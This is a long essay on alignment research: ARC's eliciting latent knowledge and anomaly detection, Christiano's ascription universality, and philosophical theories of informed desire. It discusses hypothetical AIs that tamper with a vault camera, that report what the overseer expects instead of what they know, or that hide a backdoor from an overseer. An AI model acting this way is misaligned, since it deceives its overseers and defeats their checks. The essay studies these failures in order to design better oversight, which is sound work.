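The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon changed its approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, still aims to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from a camera that merely shows one, but it does so by examining why the predictor predicts video of a diamond. In ordinary cases, the explanation involves the diamond staying in place. If the predictor gives the same video for a different reason, people should be suspicious, even if they can't identify the reason. In principle, the designers would then need only to recognise that something unusual was going on, and could do without most of $c$.

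In October 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* still listed eliciting latent knowledge as one of ARC's two central problems, but reported that ARC had dropped most of the approaches in its 2021 report. The agenda now depended on finding a mathematical definition of an explanation, so that a computer could find explanations of a network's behaviour automatically. A commenter objected that much of ARC's work relied on an assumption it hadn't defended, and ARC replied that this was probably the best critique the agenda had received. In 2025 David Matolcsi, who had worked on the theory at ARC for a little over a year, published *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts on why he had become sceptical. ARC recommended the series in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

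The most recent overview is the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the work. It reports rapid technical progress on a different problem, estimating a network's average behavior from its weights instead of by running it on samples. But anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The overview still says that solving the hacked camera case would be valuable. Outside ARC, a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives eliciting a model's latent knowledge as an example of a hard-to-supervise alignment task.

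The newer programme includes a proposal for keeping an overseer informed. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a finished network were scrambled like this, inspecting it would not reveal what it knew. The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to watch the network while it trains, and to add each fact it learns to a separate system that estimates how likely the network is to cause a catastrophe. For example, if the network learned that a new refrigerant destroys the ozone layer, the estimator would learn it too. This would make the overseer "epistemically competitive", meaning that it knows whatever the AI knows, as the two-box argument requires.

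That overseer would be a mathematical procedure, not Hugh. It would also need a precisely defined function that scores the AI's outputs, or perhaps states of the world. The author says ARC has spent very little time on this recently. If the function scores states of the world, someone still has to specify in which of them Hugh would consider the diamond safe.

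## Defining "better informed" without choosing one translation

Informed approval requires Hugh to know whatever Arthur knows, and its formula uses one particular translation, $c$, from Arthur's world-model to Hugh's. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to state the requirement without choosing a translation, or even settling what the AI believes. He requires the overseer to be at least as well informed as the AI's computation under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. He calls this property ascription universality and treats the definition as preliminary.

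### Reading beliefs into a program

The overseer, $A$, is a question-answering system, such as a person with AI assistants. To find out what $A$ believes, we ask it in some fixed language $L$, such as English. This would fail for a dishonest system, but designers who plan to rely on $A$'s answers only need to consider the beliefs it can report.

The computation that $A$ oversees, $C$, might be Arthur or the process that trained Arthur, and it may not answer questions. Christiano lists several ways to ascribe beliefs to it anyway. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, its moves suggest how much it thinks a pawn is worth. If we assume that it is trying to pass for a human player, the same moves suggest what it thinks a human would do. If another program outputs 1 for a prime number but would have output 0 had the number been composite, we could say that it knows the number is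 prime. Christiano isn't sure anyone can make this precise, because it involves supposing that a mathematical fact is false. We can also ascribe beliefs to one part of a program, or two sets of beliefs to a program that answers differently in English and Spanish.

Christiano doesn't try to decide which of these are the program's real beliefs. He doubts that even a human has a single set of real beliefs.

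### Epistemic dominance

Write $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ for the overseer's expectation of some quantity $X$, and $\mathbb{E}^2[X]$ for the computation's expectation under one reading. We can't require the overseer to be more accurate about everything, because true information sometimes misleads. It is true that the right-hand box carries a label saying "diamond", and learning this would lead Hugh to the wrong box. Christiano instead asks which of the two an outside perspective, with expectations $\mathbb{E}$, would trust. The overseer's beliefs dominate the computation's if

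$$\mathbb{E}[\,X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\,]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$. Here $\Phi$ is any simple piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, for example that one estimate is about 0.3 and the other about 0.9.

Let $X$ be 1 if a plan leaves the diamond safe and 0 otherwise. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that $X = 1$ at 0.3 and the computation gives 0.9. If the overseer dominates, someone who holds the outside perspective and hears both numbers will put the chance at 0.3. If hearing the 0.9 would move them to 0.5, they think the computation reflects something the overseer missed, and the overseer doesn't dominate.

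The earlier condition for informed oversight was that the agent can't foresee any error in its rating. That condition depends on the agent's expectations, so we have to know them to check it. Dominance uses the outside perspective's expectations instead, and we can check it separately for each reading of the agent.

No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, $A[C]$, that get more resources when $C$ is more complex and may also be able to inspect $C$ as it runs. He hopes $A[C]$ would need to be only slightly more powerful than $C$. Here $\mathbb{E}^{\rho(C)}$ denotes the beliefs that a procedure $\rho$ ascribes to $C$. $A[C]$ epistemically dominates $C$, relative to $\mathbb{E}$ and $L$, if the beliefs it states in $L$ dominate $\mathbb{E}^{\rho(C)}$ for every reasonable $\rho$.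 The family is ascription universal if $A[C]$ epistemically dominates $C$ for every $C$.

In plain words, the overseer must do at least as well as the computation under every reasonable reading of it.

The comparison with another system is essential. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* quotes a looser definition, on which a system qualifies if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any others we could ascribe to it. An automatic streetlight would qualify, even though it would be useless as an overseer for Arthur. When its lamp is on, it "believes" that it is dark, and nobody could ascribe any further beliefs to it.

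### Alice and Bob in a room of atoms

One of Christiano's examples involves an AI that thinks in atoms and an overseer who thinks in people. It works like this:

1. $C$ searches through programs until it finds one, $f$, that correctly answers a set of old questions.
2. To answer a new question about a room, $f$ simulates the room atom by atom and reads the answer off the result.
3. Alice and Bob are in the room, so a reasonable procedure might ascribe to $C$ a great many beliefs about them, although $f$ has no variable for either.
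4. The overseer follows the simulation on the old questions and sees that its physics predicts the answers well. By Bayes' rule, the physics is probably accurate.
5. The overseer then searches for a "bridging" hypothesis that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people. A hypothesis gains support if it explains things the overseer already knows about Alice and Bob.
6. With a well-supported bridge, the overseer can run the simulation on a new question and report what it implies about Alice.

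The bridging hypothesis is a translation. The definition doesn't mention a translation, but the overseer must find one to meet the definition here. Christiano hopes that finding a bridge won't be much harder than $C$'s original search, because a physics that explains facts about people must already contain part of the bridge.

A less familiar kind of reasoning makes the search harder. Suppose $f$ forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a square table $B$. Row $i$ stands for an event, with $X_i = 1$ if the event happens and $X_i = 0$ if it doesn't, and the entry $B_{ij}$ plays the role of the expected value of $X_i X_j$. If the context implies that $X_i = 1$, then $X_i X_j = X_j$, so the program requires $B_{ij} = B_{jj}$. It imposes many constraints like this, picks the table with the largest determinant among those that satisfy them all, and gives the top-left entry as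 its forecast. Nothing in the program indicates what the other rows stand for. Row 7 might stand for a cut in interest rates, and $B_{77}$ might be the program's estimate of its probability.

To match that opinion, the overseer has to work out which event goes with which row. Christiano thinks a good Bayesian might manage it, because the right pairing explains both why the table obeys those constraints and why the forecasts succeed. A wrong pairing would need a separate explanation for each. He calls this discussion speculative because he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that could handle such a case.

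### An overseer made of many people

Hugh couldn't do any of this by himself, so the intended overseer is Hugh with a great deal of help. To judge whether a plan keeps the diamond safe, he could ask one assistant what the plan does to the door, another what it does to the camera, and another whether anything could make the camera show a diamond that isn't there. Each assistant is another Hugh with assistants of his own, so he can divide his question further. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and the process goes four levels deep, Hugh has 11,110 assistants, none of whom needs to understand the whole plan. Christiano calls the idealised version HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

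Nobody could staff such an organisation with people. Christiano proposes approximating it with iterated amplification, in which designers train a model to imitate Hugh working with a few assistants, give Hugh copies of that model as his next assistants, and repeat. Debate is another candidate. A person judges between two AI debaters, and the debates are longer for more complex computations.

Whether either could be universal depends on whether a large enough team of people can carry out every kind of reasoning that works. Some kinds may be beyond human understanding however finely the team divides the question. In practical versions, the assistants might train alongside $C$, share its internal state, and look up the examples it learned from. Christiano thought that none of the practical versions he listed was plausibly universal without further ideas. He was more hopeful about a computation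 that designs a new way of reasoning and adopts it with little testing, because an overseer who already understands the designer would know its basis for predicting that the new method will work, and could start from there. He was much more worried about opaque methods that "just work".

### Does "reasonable" bring the translation back?

Christiano calls the word "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in his definition. His guideline is that ascribing beliefs shouldn't itself involve the hard computation. Suppose a procedure ignores the streetlight's behavior, calculates tomorrow's weather on a supercomputer and ascribes the forecast to the streetlight as a belief. If this counted as reasonable, an overseer would have to match the supercomputer to dominate the streetlight, because the outside perspective would have good reason to trust the forecast.

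A commenter raised a more fundamental objection. He had argued elsewhere that nobody can work out what an imperfectly rational agent wants from its behaviour, even by assuming that the simplest explanation is right, and he thought the same was true of beliefs. If so, we decide what a program believes by interpreting it, rather than discovering what it believes, and "prescribing beliefs" would be a more accurate term than "ascribing beliefs".

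Christiano largely answers this in his reply to a related question. He doesn't assume there is any fact about what a system believes. People may say that an adding program has beliefs about arithmetic, or about which operations will please God. Arbitrary beliefs like these don't cause the overseer a problem, because there is no reason, from the outside, to think they are accurate. A computation is hard to dominate only when something it does makes its beliefs accurate.

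So the designers only have to make the set of reasonable procedures wide enough to include $c$, without identifying it, and the overseer has to find $c$ or something equally informative. The designers still have to make a judgement about translations, because if the set leaves out the reading on which Arthur knows about the robbery, an overseer could pass the test without knowing about the robbery.

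### A perspective that knows no chemistry

Dominance also depends on whose perspective $\mathbb{E}$ is. If Hugh has just thought of a random number, then from his perspective no overseer who doesn't know the number can be universal. A commenter suggested a weaker condition, that once Hugh has heard the overseer's estimate of $X$, further information about either set of beliefs shouldn't change his estimate. Christiano answered with a counterexample. Let $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ be two quantities that are hard to estimate, and let $X$ be whichever one is selected by a bit that Hugh knows and the overseer doesn't. Suppose the overseer estimates $Z_0$ at 0.2 and $Z_1$ at 0.8, so its estimate of $X$ is 0.5. If the bit selects $Z_1$, Hugh will move his estimate of $X$ to 0.8 when he hears the overseer's estimate of $Z_1$. The overseer therefore fails the weaker condition too, only because it doesn't know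 Hugh's bit.

An outside perspective that knows too little is more dangerous. Christiano's own plan leads to one. He expects people to behave badly when they receive arbitrarily complex inputs, so he wants to give each person in the organisation only small, simple ones. People restricted in this way can't use everything they know, so their organisation can be universal only from a perspective that is equally limited. He admits that asking whether this limited perspective is good enough risks begging the question.

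A commenter thought the sensible default was to distrust any perspective poorer than one's own. Christiano replied that you should be "pretty happy" if somebody convinced you that a version of you who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to yield good outcomes, even though the AI might still cause a chemical disaster that any chemist could have predicted. He also conceded that a system that is universal only from an impoverished perspective "may or may not be OK", and that a good definition wouldn't produce such statements. He expected to replace his current definition before anybody relied on it.

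The definition protects ignorant people somewhat better than the chemistry example suggests. Someone who has never studied chemistry can still trust a program that has correctly predicted thousands of reactions. If Arthur's plan depends on such a program, the overseer has to understand what the program implies about the plan, even from that person's perspective. Christiano makes the same point about an image classifier that works for reasons he can't see. The danger comes from beliefs that are accurate for reasons the person judging can't recognise, such as beliefs based on a method that Arthur derived from theory and never tested where anyone could see.

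A smaller problem is that $C$ might succeed by luck. The commenter who distrusted poorer perspectives also asked how $C$ might trick $A[C]$, and Christiano gave the example of a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor can be expected to work, a universal overseer knows about it. But a computation might still succeed by assuming something that looked silly and turned out to be true, and a search through enough computations would eventually find one that did. Christiano's remedy is to treat the whole search as $C$, so that the overseer has to understand what the search was selecting for.

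### Making Hugh's answers true

An argument from logic suggests that translations may be too easy to find. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains, Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, which is a collection of objects and an interpretation of the words that together make all the sentences true.

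The philosopher Hilary Putnam used results of this kind against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is the way it is however we think about it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he first made the argument in 1978 and developed it in 1980 and 1981. If an ideal theory passes every conceivable test, some interpretation of its words makes it true of the world. A realist who thinks the theory could still be false has to explain why that interpretation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents this as a dilemma between two options that Putnam thought absurd: either a theory that passes every test could be false, or a perfectly clear word like "cat" is massively indeterminate.

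The same argument applies to a reporter, the model that reads an AI's internal state and answers people's questions. Hugh's answers take the place of the theory, and the AI's world-model takes the place of the world. Suppose the vault also contains a glass copy of the diamond. Hugh watches the video and answers that the diamond is on the pedestal and the copy is in a drawer. In the AI's model, the copy is on the pedestal and the diamond is in the drawer. A reporter can make both of Hugh's answers true by using "diamond" for whatever the AI represents as the copy, and "copy" for whatever it represents as the diamond. This reporter isn't a human simulator, since it takes its answers from the AI's model, but it mistranslates the AI's concepts.

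More training helps with this particular mistake, because the swapped dictionary gives wrong answers whenever Hugh is right. But a flexible reporter could change dictionaries with each question, working out what Hugh would say and then building an interpretation that makes his answer true. Its answers would match a human simulator's exactly, even though each was "true" of the AI's model under some interpretation. So requiring the reporter to translate doesn't prevent this unless the designers also limit how it may translate.

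Many philosophers reply to Putnam that causes fix what words refer to, so "cat" refers to cats because cats led people to use the word. Designers can try something similar because they can change a network's internals. If some part of the network represents the diamond's location, then changing that part should change the network's behavior in the same way that moving the diamond would.

### Mapping any network to any algorithm

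Causal abstraction turns this idea into a test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the test on a task with four objects, where the network must output "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. One algorithm for the task first records whether the first pair matches. To check for this step, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the supposed record from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm. The record needn't sit in a single neuron. Before the copying, a reversible function called an alignment map re-describes the network's internal state as a new set of variables, and the researchers train this map to make the test succeed.

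Sutter and colleagues proved that the test is uninformative if the alignment map can be any reversible function, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input. For each possible output, every layer must have a state that leads to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. Roughly, because the input can be recovered from every layer, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm itself and then return an internal state that produces the desired output.

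They also found such maps by training, even for networks that violate the last condition. With their most flexible map, a randomly initialised network, which had learned nothing, agreed with the algorithm in over 80% of tests. They then tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on sentences like one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The match with the algorithm was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. A reporter with this much freedom could attribute a belief about the diamond to an AI that has no beliefs about diamonds.

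*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to older "triviality arguments" by Putnam and John Searle, which say that under loose enough standards, almost any physical system would count as running almost any program. The theorem shows that adding causal requirements, which many philosophers expected to block these arguments, isn't enough while the mapping is unrestricted.

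### Which mappings to allow

The usual restriction is to linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the space of internal states but can't bend it. One justification is that the rest of a network can easily use information stored in a form that linear maps can read. The results of Sutter and colleagues fit this idea fairly well. In the largest language model, flexible maps matched the algorithm at every stage of training, while linear maps came close only once the model had learned the task. They found this suggestive but couldn't turn the intuition into an argument. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate. If an AI stored the diamond's location that way, a linear reporter would miss it.

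Linear maps can also find things that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map on a language model to support a rule English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". The map succeeded by linking two unrelated directions in the model's internal state, one that distinguishes men from women and another that controls the verb.

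They found a similar link in a more plausible case, two-digit addition, where a model might keep track of whether to carry a one. Their map located a "carry" variable that reliably changed the tens digit when they altered it. Yet when they deleted the two dimensions containing it, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, but the model evidently didn't need the variable much. For a reporter, a deletion test like this is a useful addition to the linear restriction.

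Another proposal would require each concept to have its own block of the network's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between two models under every corresponding intervention doesn't show where the lower-level model represents each concept. Philosophers have also suggested allowing only "natural" mappings, or starting from an independent theory of what gives a state its content. Geiger and colleagues point out that the ability to predict and control the network can't justify such limits by itself, because the strange mappings also provide perfect control.

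Their own justification is generalisation. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and who really uses the general algorithm, should also succeed with pairs of arrows. Likewise, a mapping that reflects how a system works should keep working on inputs that nobody used to find it. This test catches some false matches. For example, Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed on sentences with names that weren't in its training data.

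Generalisation is probably the best justification available, but it helps least with tampering that nobody ever discovers, which is where Hugh most needs it. No test can cover such tampering, so a false translation could pass every test and still be wrong about it.

Christiano's definition also needs a limit on which mappings are allowed. If a mapping can do unlimited work itself, even a random network could count as knowing how to solve any task. But a generous limit is less of a problem for his definition than for a reporter. Under his definition, allowing too many mappings only gives the overseer extra work. A reporter has to settle on one translation, so each extra mapping the designers allow is another it might wrongly choose.

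## Whether a better-informed overseer is still the right judge

Suppose somebody solves the translation problem, and Hugh knows everything relevant that Arthur knows. Faked videos and forged labels no longer affect his ratings. But learning so much may have changed what Hugh cares about as well as what he believes, and Arthur is supposed to work for the Hugh who hasn't learned it. Philosophers have long argued about a similar figure, because many of them define what is good for a person as whatever they would want if fully informed.

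### What an informed person would want for you

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post crazy88 co-wrote, traces ideal advisor theories back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.) The idea is appealing because someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, wouldn't want it if they knew what it was. Richard Brandt worked out a detailed version in 1979. He proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. He considered the desires that survive to be the rational ones.

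However, what an informed person wants for himself can be a bad guide to what his uninformed self should do. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but his informed self already knows, so he doesn't want to look it up. Peter Railton addressed this problem in a 1986 essay, later reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003). He imagines a person, $A$, and an improved version, $A^+$, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and never errs in choosing means to his ends. What is good for $A$ depends on what $A^+$ would want $A$ to want if $A^+$ were about to be in $A$'s position. This is the advice model, which also helped when the question itself disturbed Hugh.

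In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and that the advice follows from those facts. Lonnie can therefore discover his interests without an adviser. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to find a bottle of 7-Up, drinks it and feels better. After several such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill, although he may never find out why they work.

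The same mechanism offers a partial test of an informed overseer. If Hugh follows his informed self's advice and keeps finding himself better off, he has some evidence that the informed self represents his interests. The test works better for choosing drinks than for choosing careers, because Railton accepts that people can go through life without noticing some of their most basic interests. The test would also be unreliable if a plan changed Hugh's idea of being better off.

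### The same facts, shown differently

David Velleman objected to Brandt's definition in 1988. His point was that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that different representations move them differently. Suppose Hugh has rats in his cellar and Arthur proposes poison. Arthur can tell Hugh that the poison kills a rat over several days by stopping its blood from clotting, or show him a film of it happening. Hugh might rate the plan at 0.8 after reading the sentence and at 0.3 after seeing the film. The argument goes as follows:

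1. The same fact can appear in words, figures, diagrams or pictures.
2. A person's desires can depend on which of these he has in mind.
3. Requiring him to know all the facts doesn't determine which he has in mind.
4. So there may be no single answer to what he would want if fully informed.

Brandt could reply that the film contains facts that the sentence leaves out, such as how the rat moves. But a ten-page list of the rat's movements could supply those facts and still leave Hugh unmoved. This problem differs from the one at the vault door, where Hugh's rating would have changed if "secure the vault" had mentioned Mary. Hugh could have every detail about the rat and still give two different ratings, depending on how those details were presented.

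Brandt's demand for vividness seems to favour the film, but a vivid film of a dying rat would have to be matched by an equally vivid film of what the rats might do to Hugh's family, and someone has to decide what counts as equal. A more modest reply accepts that Hugh's informed rating is sometimes a range. Suppose he rates poison between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on how the information is presented, and sealing the holes in the cellar wall between 0.85 and 0.9. Then Arthur should seal the holes, and nobody has to decide whether the film or the sentence is the proper way to inform Hugh. When the ranges overlap, Arthur can ask Hugh, who will at least know that he has seen both presentations.

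Velleman's objection bears directly on translation, because the map $c$ doesn't specify how to present its result, $c(s')$, to Hugh. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are two faithful presentations and $r$ is his rating of what he is shown, it can happen that

$$r\big(m_1(c(s'))\big) = 0.8 \quad \text{and} \quad r\big(m_2(c(s'))\big) = 0.3.$$

So designers could have a perfectly accurate $c$ and still not have defined informed approval.

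### Lives that nobody can compare

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the whole approach "unworkable". His central argument concerns the experience an informed judge would need. Suppose Hugh wants a new career, and Arthur has found him two options, keeping a lighthouse on a remote island or running an emergency ward.

1. A person can judge some lives only by experiencing them.
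2. Experiencing one life can leave him unable to experience another without bias.
3. A fully informed judge has to compare all the lives available.
4. So he may be unable to compare them fairly from any single standpoint.

After ten years in the emergency ward, Hugh would find the island quieter than a newcomer would. The obvious way to stop one life from affecting how he experiences the next is to wipe his memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and that the shock might drive the judge mad. He also expects the judge's opinions to vary over time, so that his informed selves would disagree with one another. And a judge who has known near-perfection might decide that his ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be better off dead after severe brain damage.

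Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument and surveys the replies. In a 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa rejects the first premise because he thinks a judge could assess a life from facts about what it is like, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell, in a thesis from the same year, proposes that the judge compare lives in pairs. He accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, which is all we expect when people compare flavours of ice cream. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument depends on requiring that the judge never err, a standard no moral system could meet.

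One commenter on Gwern's post found it easy to judge that Alice, who spends her one day of life reading a good book, does better than Bob, who spends his being beaten up by baboons. Sobel's defenders could answer, as another commenter did, that finding one program that halts doesn't solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Both commenters are right. There may be no method for ranking every pair of lives, but Arthur only needs to compare the actions available to it, and most of those comparisons are like the one between Alice and Bob. For the rest, a third commenter suggested treating the lives as incomparable. Just as a definition of baldness shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs, an account of Hugh's good needn't rank the lighthouse against the ward.

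The post by crazy88 and a co-author considers replacing the single judge with a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, each developing along a different path, and let them vote and trade. Nobody would need amnesia, and voting would combine the members' views into one decision. But no member would have lived every life, and if most paths led to madness, a parliament drawn at random would be mad too. crazy88 and the co-author accept such flaws because they want a way to find out what a person values, rather than a definition of those values.

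This defence only partly applies to approval. The designers can treat informed approval as a rough guide to Hugh's values, but Arthur searches for the action that scores highest on it, even if an error caused the high score. A bias that does little harm in an adviser's occasional opinion can therefore do a lot of harm when Arthur optimizes for approval.

Informing Hugh makes sense if his approval is a guide, meaning that his ratings are estimates of something, such as how good a plan is by his own standards. A commenter on Gwern's post quotes the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with a watch, whose battery we check because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If whatever it showed were automatically the right time, we would have no reason to check. If Hugh's ratings are estimates, though, it matters whether he is still estimating the same thing once he is informed.

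Sobel's objection is only partly about representation. Arthur might predict exactly how living on the island would affect Hugh and still be unable to explain it in words Hugh would understand, because Hugh will lack the concept until he has lived there. Finding the right part of Arthur's world-model wouldn't help, because the concept is missing from Hugh's.

### An adviser with different concerns

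Connie Rosati (1995) questions whether a person's better-informed self has authority over her. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs more empathy than she has to appreciate fully how this makes them feel, and may then want her to be gentler. But she may see no reason to care what this more sympathetic person wants, any more than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would like them to.

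1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about.
2. To appreciate all her options, her informed self may need emotional capacities that she lacks.
3. Those capacities can change what the informed self cares about.
4. So the informed self's advice may not connect with anything she cares about.

Rosati also doubted that such an adviser is possible. She thought that anyone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn obtuseness would have to be so changeable that they would have no independent personality with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks her argument shows only that such a person is hard to imagine.

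Beaulieu (1997) replies to the worry about authority by counting people's ideals among their motives. If the blunt woman already wishes she were kinder, her informed self represents that wish. Rosati allowed that an informed self can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person want to understand things better. Neither point helps if the woman has no wish to be kinder. Rosati also feared that becoming fully informed would change a personality so much that repugnant traits might develop unnoticed.

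Norlin responds differently, arguing that Rosati's objections apply to accounts that define full information as everything there is to know. Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Informed approval looks less vulnerable to her objections, because Christiano requires Hugh to know only what the AI knows. But an AI may learn things that Hugh can't understand with his present abilities. If the designers give him only what he can understand, Arthur will again be able to foresee errors in his ratings. If they improve his abilities so that he can understand the rest, they may replace his standards. Let $U$ be the value of an action by the present Hugh's standards, as in informed oversight, and $U^+$ its value by the improved Hugh's. The improved Hugh's ratings could be right on average for $U^+$ and still be far off for $U$.

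Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that Railton's advice model is incomplete because it doesn't specify how the informed self should decide what to want for the actual self. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this doesn't show that cleaning it would be good for the neighbour. Similarly, the informed self could want things for the actual self that suit only the informed self. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent means promoting someone's good, which the account was meant to define.

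Shemmer would restrict the advice to what the actual self could reasonably accept. The informed self must be able to justify it to the actual self, or to somebody the actual self has good reason to trust. A man about to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin could accept advice to put the glass down, because he can check what is in it and already wants to live. But if the informed self has tried vanilla ice cream and prefers it, while the actual self has tasted only chocolate, Shemmer thinks the advice to want vanilla fails, because nothing connects the flavour to any aim the actual self already has. Advice to adopt the informed self's religion also fails if the evidence permitted his conversion without requiring it. Shemmer concludes that the restricted account excludes too much to match our ordinary idea of a person's good.

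The restriction has clear advantages as a rule for Arthur, though. The designers could count an informed rating only if the informed Hugh could explain it to the present Hugh in terms of aims the present Hugh already has. Hugh would then miss some pleasures that he can't yet understand, but that loss is small, since he remains free to try vanilla. The rule would also stop his informed self from committing him to a new religion. Rosati's objection isn't about translation, and a perfect $c$ might even make the problem worse by teaching Hugh more. But this safeguard does require translation, because somebody has to put the informed Hugh's reasons into words that the present Hugh can follow.

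### When a translation decides a question of value

Some translations settle what Hugh should think before he has heard the facts. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, people who are used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts. A chimpanzee can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and lacks recursive language, in which phrases can fit inside other phrases without limit. Even if nobody disputes these facts, anyone who redefines "person" in terms of such parts must either include chimpanzees or leave them out, and so decides how much to care about them.

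For Arthur, this becomes a choice between translations. Suppose its world-model describes brains by their parts and has no category of persons. Translation $c_1$ counts a creature as a person if it can plan and feel empathy, while $c_2$ also requires recursive language. They agree about every adult Hugh has dealt with. Arthur considers a drug trial that would injure 50 chimpanzees. Hugh rates the trial at 0.02 if he hears under $c_1$ that it will injure 50 persons, but at 0.9 if he hears under $c_2$ that it will injure nobody. No brain scan could show which translation is accurate. The designers would probably notice that $c_2$ also excludes newborn babies and amend it, but the amendment would be another judgement about values.

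Approval-direction has a good answer here. The AI translates the parts, telling Hugh about the frontal cortex, the planning, the empathy and the missing language, and lets him decide the category. It can explain what a frontal cortex is without taking a view on how much having one matters.

Arthur still has to notice that the case needs explaining. Yudkowsky suggests that a formal solution might handle the typical cases of a concept automatically, then find the doubtful ones and ask about them. But whether a case is doubtful also depends on what Hugh values. Chimpanzees differ from people in thousands of ways, and most of them, like having more hair, probably don't matter to him. Arthur could learn which ones do from how Hugh treats other borderline cases, such as dogs or patients in a coma. If Arthur learned the wrong lesson, it would never raise the chimpanzee case with Hugh.

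His answer may not be an opinion he already held. Someone who has never heard of recursive language has no view about its moral importance. He forms one while reading, and he might have formed a different one if he had read the page about empathy first. Arthur may be able to predict the outcome for a given order of pages, but somebody has to choose the order.

### When the overseer's own concepts fail

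New knowledge can damage more than one concept at a time. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* uses the term for what an agent, human or not, goes through when its model of reality changes. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a world-model that contains coins, furniture, people and pets. When a prankster replaces this with a model of particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours, which the new model doesn't provide.

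Wei Dai suspects that human values need similar inputs. In everyday life we divide the world into ourselves, other people and inanimate matter. We treat pain as a label attached to a person, and being selfish is easy because one object in our model is already labelled "self". Physics has no such labels, so a person who concludes that only atoms exist can feel that nothing he valued is real. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes this despair as an ontology identification problem. People evolved a way of representing one another and desires that respond to that representation, and those desires don't respond when someone pictures a cloud of atoms. In much the same way, the diamond maximiser stops caring about carbon when it learns that carbon has parts.

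The entry on LessWrong gives loss of religious faith as a clear human example. Wei Dai considers it a mild one, since someone who stops believing in God can still believe in the self, other people and matter as before. A commenter pointed out that it could still change everything for someone who puts pleasing God strictly above all other aims. The other aims almost never affect that person's decisions while they believe, but they govern the person's whole life once the belief is gone.

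People mostly avoid a crisis over physics by keeping their everyday model and consulting a formula when they need one. Wei Dai calls this clever but doubts that it would still work in a future with copied or merged minds. For example, a democrat who believes in one vote per person has no ready answer for a voter who makes a million copies of himself. Wei Dai also raises the possibility that no principled translation exists, because our everyday models evolved without any need for one, in which case nihilism might be a reasonable response.

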